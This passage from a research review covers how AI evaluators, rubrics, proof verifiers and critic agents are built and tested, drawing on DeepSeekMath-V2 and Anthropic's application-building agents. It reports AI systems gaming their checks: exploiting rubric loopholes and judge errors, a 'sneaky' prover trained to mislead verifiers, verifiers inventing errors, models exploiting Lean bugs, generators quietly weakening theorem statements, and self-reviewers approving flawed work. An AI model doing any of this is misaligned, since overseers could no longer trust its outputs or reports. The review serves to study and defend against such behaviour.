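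They keep the criterion specific and close the loophole. A repair model chooses from seven kinds of edit, such as adding a condition for when the criterion applies or listing things that should earn no credit. It can also change "score 1–5 based on factual accuracy" to allow at most 2 if any claim is verifiably false. An edit must lower the fool rate without reducing agreement between judges on a development set. Edits that met this requirement lowered the fool rate to 36.0%, while agreement on the main test slipped from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the agreement requirement, the fool rate fell to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

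These rates are approximate. On 42 answers that three people had also labelled, the verifier caught 16 of the 19 exploits but flagged six genuine answers as exploits.

A separate repair drops criteria that distinguish between answers without favouring the ones people prefer. It raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but they did just as well with no rubric. In the five settings where a judge without a rubric gave usable verdicts, accuracy averaged 68.7%, against 68.5% with the repaired rubric. The two main improvements came from different rubrics, and judges using the one with the 36.0% fool rate predicted preferences with only 64.9% accuracy. Roy and colleagues leave training with their rubrics to future work.

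### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric that works at the start of training may stop working later, because once most answers meet every criterion, GRPO has little left to learn from except the judge's errors. A rubric that every answer fails causes a similar problem at the start.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore train a rubric writer alongside the generator. Both start from the same model. At each step, the generator writes several answers and the rubric writer several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. The generator's reward for an answer is its average score. The rubric writer earns a reward for four things:

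- its rubric spreads the answers' scores apart;
- its criteria differ from one another;
- its rubric resembles a reference rubric;
- answers revised with its help score better on the reference rubric.

The first of these is risky on its own. A criterion about whether an answer opens with a greeting could separate the answers perfectly without measuring anything useful. The reference rubrics, which come with HealthBench, are meant to prevent this. Ding and colleagues also tried training without them and instead measured the benefit of a revision with the writer's own rubric. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is a second medical test, and FollowBench measures how often the model satisfies every constraint in an instruction.

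| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 12.4 | 38.8 |
| Fixed HealthBench rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics with references | 20.8 | 16.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing rubrics without references | 18.9 | 11.3 | 34.5 |

With references, the changing rubrics did much better than the fixed ones on all three tests. Without them, the model improved on HealthBench-Hard but got worse on the other two. So the best version still needs somebody to write a rubric for every training prompt, which model-written rubrics were supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored both the training and the medical tests. They warn that two models built from the same base may reinforce each other's biases. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains both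 models and divides the updates between them according to how informative the rewards are.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises rubrics only between stages of training. Fan and Yoon were responding to judges that give credit for missing content. When they edited answers to remove the information a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before. Loose wording can encourage this. For example, a remark that guidelines vary by region may satisfy the criterion "considers the patient's location". The revised criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient is.

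The system proposes such changes after looking at the generator's recent answers. It accepts a change only if it improves the judge's agreement with reference verdicts on held-out cases and a review finds that the meaning is the same. It also gives more weight to types of criteria that the generator often fails. Compared with GRPO using a fixed judge, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, and HealthBench-Hard scores by 2.5 to 3.2.

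Those gains don't show how much the revisions contributed, because the method also changes how the judge gives credit and adds a reward for answers from which a small model can recover key facts. The rule against changing a criterion's meaning keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the generator already does. But it would also preserve a requirement that was wrong from the start, like the 0.0% in the ivermectin rubric.

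## A proof verifier and the model that checks it: DeepSeekMath-V2

For mathematics problems with a numerical answer, developers can reward the generator without a rubric whenever its final answer matches the answer key. This has worked very well for competitions that grade only answers, but it doesn't check the reasoning. A generator can reach the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by guessing the general rule from a few small cases. Many problems also ask for a proof, which has no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs when asked to check them.

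A proof evaluator has to read the argument and find the real errors without reporting imaginary ones. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a system in which a verifier checks proofs and a meta-verifier checks the verifier's objections. OpenAI had run into some of the same difficulties in two projects a year earlier.

### A code critic and a game between provers

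The first project was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell when a critique had missed it, which is hard to do with ordinary code. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

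On code with natural errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. These results are connected because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention both real bugs and false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus caught more bugs and produced more false alarms. They did not know which bonus size would be best for training a generator, because testing that would have required a separate training run for each size.

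Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

The second project addressed solutions that are correct but hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

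Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger generator (the prover) to play two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Each new round trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones that had convinced earlier verifiers, so sneaky provers needed more and more training to find a new way to mislead it.

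By the end, the helpful prover produced more correct solutions than the original model, and people could check them about as well. But it was still less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

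This game needs an answer key to determine which solutions are wrong, so it can't be applied directly to proofs.

### A verifier that could invent errors

DeepSeek's verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

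A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs using the same rubric. The verifier then trained on these examples with the reward

$$R_{\text{format}}\times\left(1-|s'-s|\right)$$

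where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the expert's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof gets 0.5, and one that gives it full marks gets nothing.

This reward depends only on the score. If a proof divides by zero, the verifier can object to a valid induction step instead, give the proof a 0 and still receive the full reward. Lai and colleagues found the same fault in judges of chat answers and called it spurious correctness. It does more harm here because DeepSeek's generator uses the written objections to revise its proofs, and a false objection may lead it to rewrite a sound step.

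To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if all the reported errors are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis with no imaginary errors gets 1, or 0.5 if it misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't fit the errors it lists. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by this grade.

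The table shows the effect on a proof with a fatal error, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's analysis | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it and invents another, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no errors, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

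The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, under which it checks only the errors that the verifier reported and accepts an analysis that reports none, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Because the meta-verifier guards only against false alarms, the comparison with the expert's score is needed to guard against missed errors. Shao and colleagues expected a model to learn meta-verification more readily than verification because checking a stated objection is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes.

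On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before, so an accuracy test would have shown no benefit from the change. The meta-verifier gave these grades and had also supplied the training reward, so the improvement shows that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. Some of the improvement could come from objections that only sound convincing, and Shao and colleagues did not publish expert grades for the analyses before and after the change.

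### Paying the generator to admit its errors

The generator trains on the verifier's scores, but DeepSeek also wanted it to check its own work. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. (The next section returns to this leniency.) Shao and colleagues therefore gave the generator the verifier's rubric and had it follow each proof with a self-assessment in the same format. Its reward is

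$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_Z$ is the reward for the generator's self-assessment. $R_Z$ is calculated like the verifier's own reward, by multiplying a measure of how close the generator's score is to the verifier's by a grade for whether the errors the generator reports are real.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Proof term | Self-assessment term | Reward |
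|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls it correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Calls it fatally flawed | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Describes the minor errors | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls it correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Describes the fatal error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls it correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a given proof, the generator gets a higher reward if it assesses the proof accurately. It gets a still higher reward if it repairs the proof, so its best strategy is to look for errors, fix as many as possible and admit the rest. If the reward depended on the proof alone, a fatally flawed proof would get 0 whether or not the generator admitted the flaw.

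Under this incentive, the generator still does best by declaring a proof correct whenever it is more likely than not to be correct, which is a low standard for mathematics. Suppose the generator assigns probability $p$ to a proof being correct and $1-p$ to it being fatally flawed. Calling the proof correct earns $p$ on average. Calling it flawed earns at most $0.76p+0.24(1-p)$, which is lower whenever $p$ is above one half. A harsher penalty for false claims of correctness would raise this threshold.

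The reward also measures the generator's agreement with the verifier, which is only a proxy for honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal error, the generator gets 1.00 for hiding it and 0.76 for admitting it.

### Keeping the verifier ahead

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and a verifier trained on older proofs may start to miss them. Having experts score every new batch would be slow. Shao and colleagues first sped up this work by showing the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, then automated it as follows:

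1. The verifier analyses the proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, the meta-verifier checks them several times, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the proof gets 1.
5. Otherwise, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

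These labels then train the next verifier. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure for the agreement.

Repetition can turn a mediocre verifier into a good one if its mistakes are random. If a single check finds a subtle error 10% of the time, eight independent checks will all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But repeated checks by one model aren't independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, all 64 checks will miss it. The fourth step will then label the proof as correct, and the next verifier will be trained on that label. The meta-verifier can't help, because it only examines errors that a verifier has reported.

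The two models are also closely related. In each round, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier and then trains on proof writing, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. Kirchner and colleagues had trouble with verifiers as large as the generator, which suggests a risk here, although DeepSeek never rewarded its generator for deliberately wrong proofs.

### Who graded the results

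DeepSeek published results on six sets of problems, four graded by mathematical experts and two by the system's own verifier.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part marks on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate competition | 118 points out of 120 | Experts |
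| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Above Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the basic half, below it on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the IMO in 2024 | Scores rose with repeated self-revision | Its own verifier |

The two olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These were very strong results for late 2025, and they do not depend on the verifier's scores for its own generator's proofs. They required a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had elapsed. One model both wrote and checked the proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs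 for problems the experts judged fully solved had passed every check, and that the model had usually identified the real gaps in the others.

The last two rows are much weaker evidence because DeepSeek's generator was trained to satisfy this verifier's standards, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not. In the shortlist test, the proofs that the generator rated highest also scored well with the verifier, but training had rewarded the generator for that agreement.

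The results also don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not compare generators trained with and without it.

### Do the reasons matter?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and 11 models then judged the proofs. The models' average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when they had to identify the right errors as well as reject the proof. The benchmark's meta-verifier had the experts' analysis of each proof, so unlike DeepSeek's it could also penalise missed errors.

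Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was stricter, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. Nearly all its false rejections came from treating harmless omissions or notation as serious errors. On a set of shared problems, models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49).

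Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier, adding one change at a time. The table gives results on 94 held-out proofs, scored only on whether the verdict was right.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and its reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
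| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepts only if eight checks all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons also improved its verdicts, an improvement DeepSeek had not found. But the gain on invalid proofs was fewer than five proofs, and rebalancing the training data helped much more. Experts had mostly annotated flawed proofs, so the verifier had learned to reject proofs too readily.

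The last row shows that repeated checks are far from independent. If each check had independently missed 23% of invalid proofs, almost none would have passed all eight, but 15% did. Repetition helped, but the verifier consistently missed most of the errors that remained. The same could be true of DeepSeek's 64 checks.

Other developers have kept the simpler reward. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter verifier only for correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on their test of 238 proofs. A verifier that guesses will be right about half the time, so training sometimes rewarded repetitive or malformed reasoning, and runs could collapse within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs of it. The researchers added a second model that withholds the reward when the text looks abnormal. This model judges only fluency, so a well-written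 objection to a nonexistent error still earns the full reward.

### What a formal proof checker settles

A formal proof checker avoids many of these problems. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel checks the last step as strictly as the first, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result.

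This lets people trust proofs that nobody could read. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines, written in 11 days. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August, the company was releasing Lean versions alongside ten new results in mathematics and computer science (Willison, 2026).

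The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, the statement is false. If two quantifiers are swapped, the statement may mean only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the point itself qualifies. A generator could prove this in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

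Such mistakes are common even in published tests. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects with a machine-checked demonstration, such as a counterexample to the "theorem" or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap, so this is not an error rate. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning.

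The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a complete proof, and it affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model that writes formal proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole of this kind that earns reward. They recommend using patched software, listing the axioms each proof uses, and building strict checks into the training reward. The Lean community has released a tool, comparator, that limits the permitted axioms and bans some unsafe shortcuts, though it doesn't cover every such bug.

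Generators also change the statement they are asked to prove. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in ordinary language, reports that models weakened a conclusion, added an assumption or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. A verifier that only looks for errors in the argument may find none. The obvious safeguard is to keep the statement out of the generator's control. *QED* also reports that a single verifier asked to check the statement, the citations and the logic all at once tended to miss critical problems.

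### Translating proofs to check them

Developers could also translate an ordinary proof into Lean and check it with Lean's kernel, but the translation may fix errors that the check should catch. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". It uses "error induction" for the opposite fault, in which the translation turns a valid argument into a false formal statement.

Experts who reviewed the student proofs translated into Lean by *LeanSide* (2026) judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. An evaluator that relies on such translations is therefore least reliable on incorrect proofs, the ones it most needs to catch. In one typical case, a student had left out a matrix transpose, so the dimensions didn't match. Lean would not accept the statement, and the translating model, which revised its output until it compiled, added the missing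 transpose.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean only to produce training labels. A model writes each proof in one attempt, pairing each sentence with a formal step, without receiving Lean's feedback or revising the proof. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and everything after it are labelled incorrect. A second model then judges whether the failure was mathematical or only a mistake in the formal code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation.

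The labels also flag errors that do not exist. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, it found no mistake in 20 of 47 proofs that the procedure had marked as incorrect. Most of the disputed failures concerned the formal code, so the researchers removed every proof that had failed for that reason. Of 60 steps from the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical errors, Opus still judged 26 to be sound.

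The new verifier's reward is 0.7 times a step score, plus 0.3 if its overall verdict is right. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps the verifier marks correct times the share of incorrect steps it marks incorrect. If a proof has four correct steps and two incorrect ones, a verifier that reaches the right verdict but marks only one step incorrect, and is right about that step, gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A verifier that reaches the same verdict but marks all six steps incorrect gets only 0.3, because it marks none of the correct steps correct.

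After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. When trained instead on human labels for short mathematics solutions, the same model reached 60.3%. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. On olympiad proofs that people graded without Lean, the small verifier scored 66.4% and the commercial models scored at least 80.7%.

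## An evaluator steered by prompts alone: Anthropic's application-building agents

Developers who build on a company's finished model usually can't retrain it, but they can pair it with an evaluator. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic published an engineering report on a system that builds web pages and whole applications this way. The generator and the evaluator are both agents, language models that use tools to work through a long task. Both run on Anthropic's Claude, with different instructions. The evaluator affects the generator only through written criticism, which the generator reads before its next attempt.

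Rajasekaran found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks polished or generic. DeepSeek found similar leniency in proofs and trained its generator to assess itself honestly. Rajasekaran instead gave the judging to a second agent. That agent was also lenient at first, but tuning it to be sceptical proved far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Rajasekaran gives no figures for either approach, so this finding is based on a developer's experience rather than measurement.

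### Turning taste into criteria

A model can't answer "Is this design beautiful?" consistently. Rajasekaran replaced the question with four criteria:

- Design quality: the colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do telltale signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
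- Craft: the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and hierarchy of text sizes are sound.
- Functionality: users can tell what the page does and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality had more weight because Claude's designs were bland, while it already did well on the other two criteria. The weights therefore reflect where this generator fell short rather than how much each quality matters to users, for whom an unusable page is worse than a dull one. A developer using a different model would need to set the weights again.

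To calibrate the evaluator, Rajasekaran put scored examples with detailed breakdowns in its prompt. The examples brought its scores closer to the author's preferences and reduced drift from one round to the next. But examples may not be enough to produce useful criticism. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested models on expert critiques of mobile app screens and found that imitating a few examples often led to shallow comments that missed why a problem mattered. Human designers still wrote better critiques than any of the language-model methods.

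Rajasekaran's evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to navigate the live page and take screenshots before scoring each criterion and writing a critique. The generator then decided whether to refine the design or try a completely different look. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

### How the criteria shaped the designs

The generator's prompt also included the four criteria. Its first drafts, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than those it produced without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving the generator the criteria as instructions, which a developer could do without an evaluator.

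The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" was meant to set a standard, but it also pushed the designs towards one particular look, which Rajasekaran had not fully anticipated. A phrase in the prompt can affect the first draft, whereas a flaw in the criteria used in training takes many steps to change the generator.

Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Designs also tended to become more complicated as the generator responded to criticism, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. But stopping early can mean missing a good design. In a run for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished, dark landing page, much as expected. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a three-dimensional room with pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

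Sansford, Law and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of this kind of loop in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), using 600 requests from real users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised a screenshot of each page, a second critic turned the comments into advice about the code, and a model rewrote the page. A judge scored every version from 1 to 10 on its appearance, its code and how well it did the task.

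| Generator | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Highest-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Keeping the highest-scoring version of each page, rather than the last, increased the total gain by at least 70%, which fits Rajasekaran's preference for some middle versions. But part of this extra gain isn't real, because the same judge chose and scored the winners, so their scores include some errors in their favor, as in best-of-N sampling. The judge agreed with human preferences on 69.5% of 200 pairs of pages and disagreed on 22.0%, and the rest were ties.

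### Agreeing on what "done" means

To build complete applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, a planner that expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator built the features in stages. After each stage, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and checked the server and database behind it.

The criteria now covered product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score, and a stage failed if it missed any of them. A high score on one criterion therefore couldn't make up for failure on another, as it could with the weighted sums in the medical experiments.

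The specification left out technical detail because a mistake in that detail could have spread through everything built on it. The agents added the detail just before each stage. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The level editor stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria.

Agreeing on the criteria before any coding stops the generator from redefining success to match what it built. It also lets the generator help set its own test, so the arrangement depends on the evaluator noticing when a proposal is too easy.

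### Correcting the evaluator from its logs

Rajasekaran writes that "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent" (QA is quality assurance, the testing of software before release). In early runs, the evaluator would identify a real problem, argue that it was minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the evaluator graded reasonably, though it still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

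Reading logs is practical because written reasoning shows where a verdict went wrong, unlike a reward model's score. But this method fits the evaluator to one person's judgement on cases that person has already seen. Rajasekaran does not report testing the corrected evaluator on new cases or against anyone else's opinion, a check Sansford and colleagues made with their 200 pairs.

### A game maker at 20 times the cost

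To test the whole system, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making two-dimensional games, first from a single agent and then from the three agents together, with both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right at first, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much. It planned 16 features in ten stages and produced a game that worked, although characters could overlap with platforms and one wall was too high to jump over.

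This comparison is weak evidence of the evaluator's own contribution. The second run also had a planner and a much larger budget, and there was only one run of each kind. Rajasekaran wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator and judged the results, so a system adjusted to the author's taste had an advantage. A fairer test would have given the single agent the same budget, perhaps to make 20 attempts and keep the best one.

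Planning can help without any evaluator. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents doing customer-service tasks either a plan written for the task or shuffled text with the same number of words. The plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4).

### Does a fresh conversation make a model stricter?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for separating the two roles. Models rated the same code changes either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just written them. In a new conversation, a correct change outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating was requested in a follow-up question, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve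 insecure code in the conversation that produced it.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically half a point or less out of ten. The bias depended on whether the code appeared as the model's own earlier output, so a developer can avoid it by opening a new conversation with the same model. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias was often absent when models rated code that others had written, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may miss it.

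Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a larger effect by planting the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. The blind spot is

$$1-\frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own answer}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28.4% of those in its own answers, its blind spot is 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors.

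Planted errors may be easier to recognise than the ones a model makes. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh conversation can't help if the model doesn't recognise the error. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator.

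*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that reviewing in a fresh conversation brought little or no benefit over an ordinary self-review. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100%, combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors found.

| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
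| New conversation, work only | 28.6% |
| One review in the same conversation | 27.1% |
| New conversation, work and original prompt | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same conversation | 21.7% |

Only the last result was reliably worse than the first. Song originally reported that review in a new conversation also beat a single self-review, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that one set of self-review records could not be verified. Both kinds of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

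Song's reviewers only read the work, whereas Rajasekaran's evaluator could use the application in a browser and see what happened. Anyone who tries to play a game will notice if it ignores their input, but this fault is much harder to spot in the code. Access to the browser may therefore have helped more than separating the evaluator from the generator.

### Do judges prefer their own outputs?

Leniency in a shared conversation is different from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Self-preference could persist in a fresh conversation, because a judge might recognise its own style. Earlier studies reported a good deal of self-preference, but recent ones suggest that much of what those studies measured was something else.

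Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own bad answer because the question is too hard for it. They therefore measured how often a judge also chose an equally bad answer from another model. On a set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being better. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32.3%, leaving 6.8 percentage points of real self-preference. Across repeats of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias.

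The remaining bias can still be substantial. On the same requests, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. The bias was about zero in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, so a more capable judge can still be biased.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each pick 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections on a 7-point scale. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

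Labels, however, did change the scores. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues found almost no such effect for code, possibly because judging whether a program is secure is less open to suggestion than judging the merit of a story idea. Web design is closer to the story task, so it seems wise not to tell a design evaluator who made the page. Telling it that another model did would probably lower the scores without necessarily making them more accurate.

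### How much a critic adds

A separate critic could help only because the generator gets another attempt. Sansford and colleagues tested this by asking Distill-Qwen-14B to improve its pages without any criticism. Its scores rose by 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round with the critics. But the visual critic was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model than the generator, so the extra gain may come more from Claude's help than from the separation of roles. When Sonnet filled every role, one round raised its scores by 4.9%. The researchers did not report how much Sonnet improved its pages without a critic, which is the comparison most relevant to Anthropic's system.

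Other experiments suggest that having a critique at all matters more than its quality. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), a critic with 0.6 billion parameters led to better revisions than no critic on all five benchmarks, and much larger critics brought little further improvement. In *ToolRM* (2025), on tasks that require calling software tools, a specially trained critic raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points over no critic, but by only 2.0 over one of the same size without that training. According to *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), explicit critiques are especially useful for weaker models.

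The case against critics is strongest when the token budget is fixed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with answering a mathematics question several times and keeping the most common answer. With the same number of tokens, none of the seven was reliably better. Results were worse in all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, and reliably worse in ten. One method, Reflexion, tries again only if the model judges its answer wrong, and the smallest model never tried again because it judged every answer correct.

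Mirzaei used small models with at most 7 billion parameters, and majority voting doesn't work for web applications. But developers can generate several applications and choose one. They should compare this approach with using a critic before paying for many rounds of revision.

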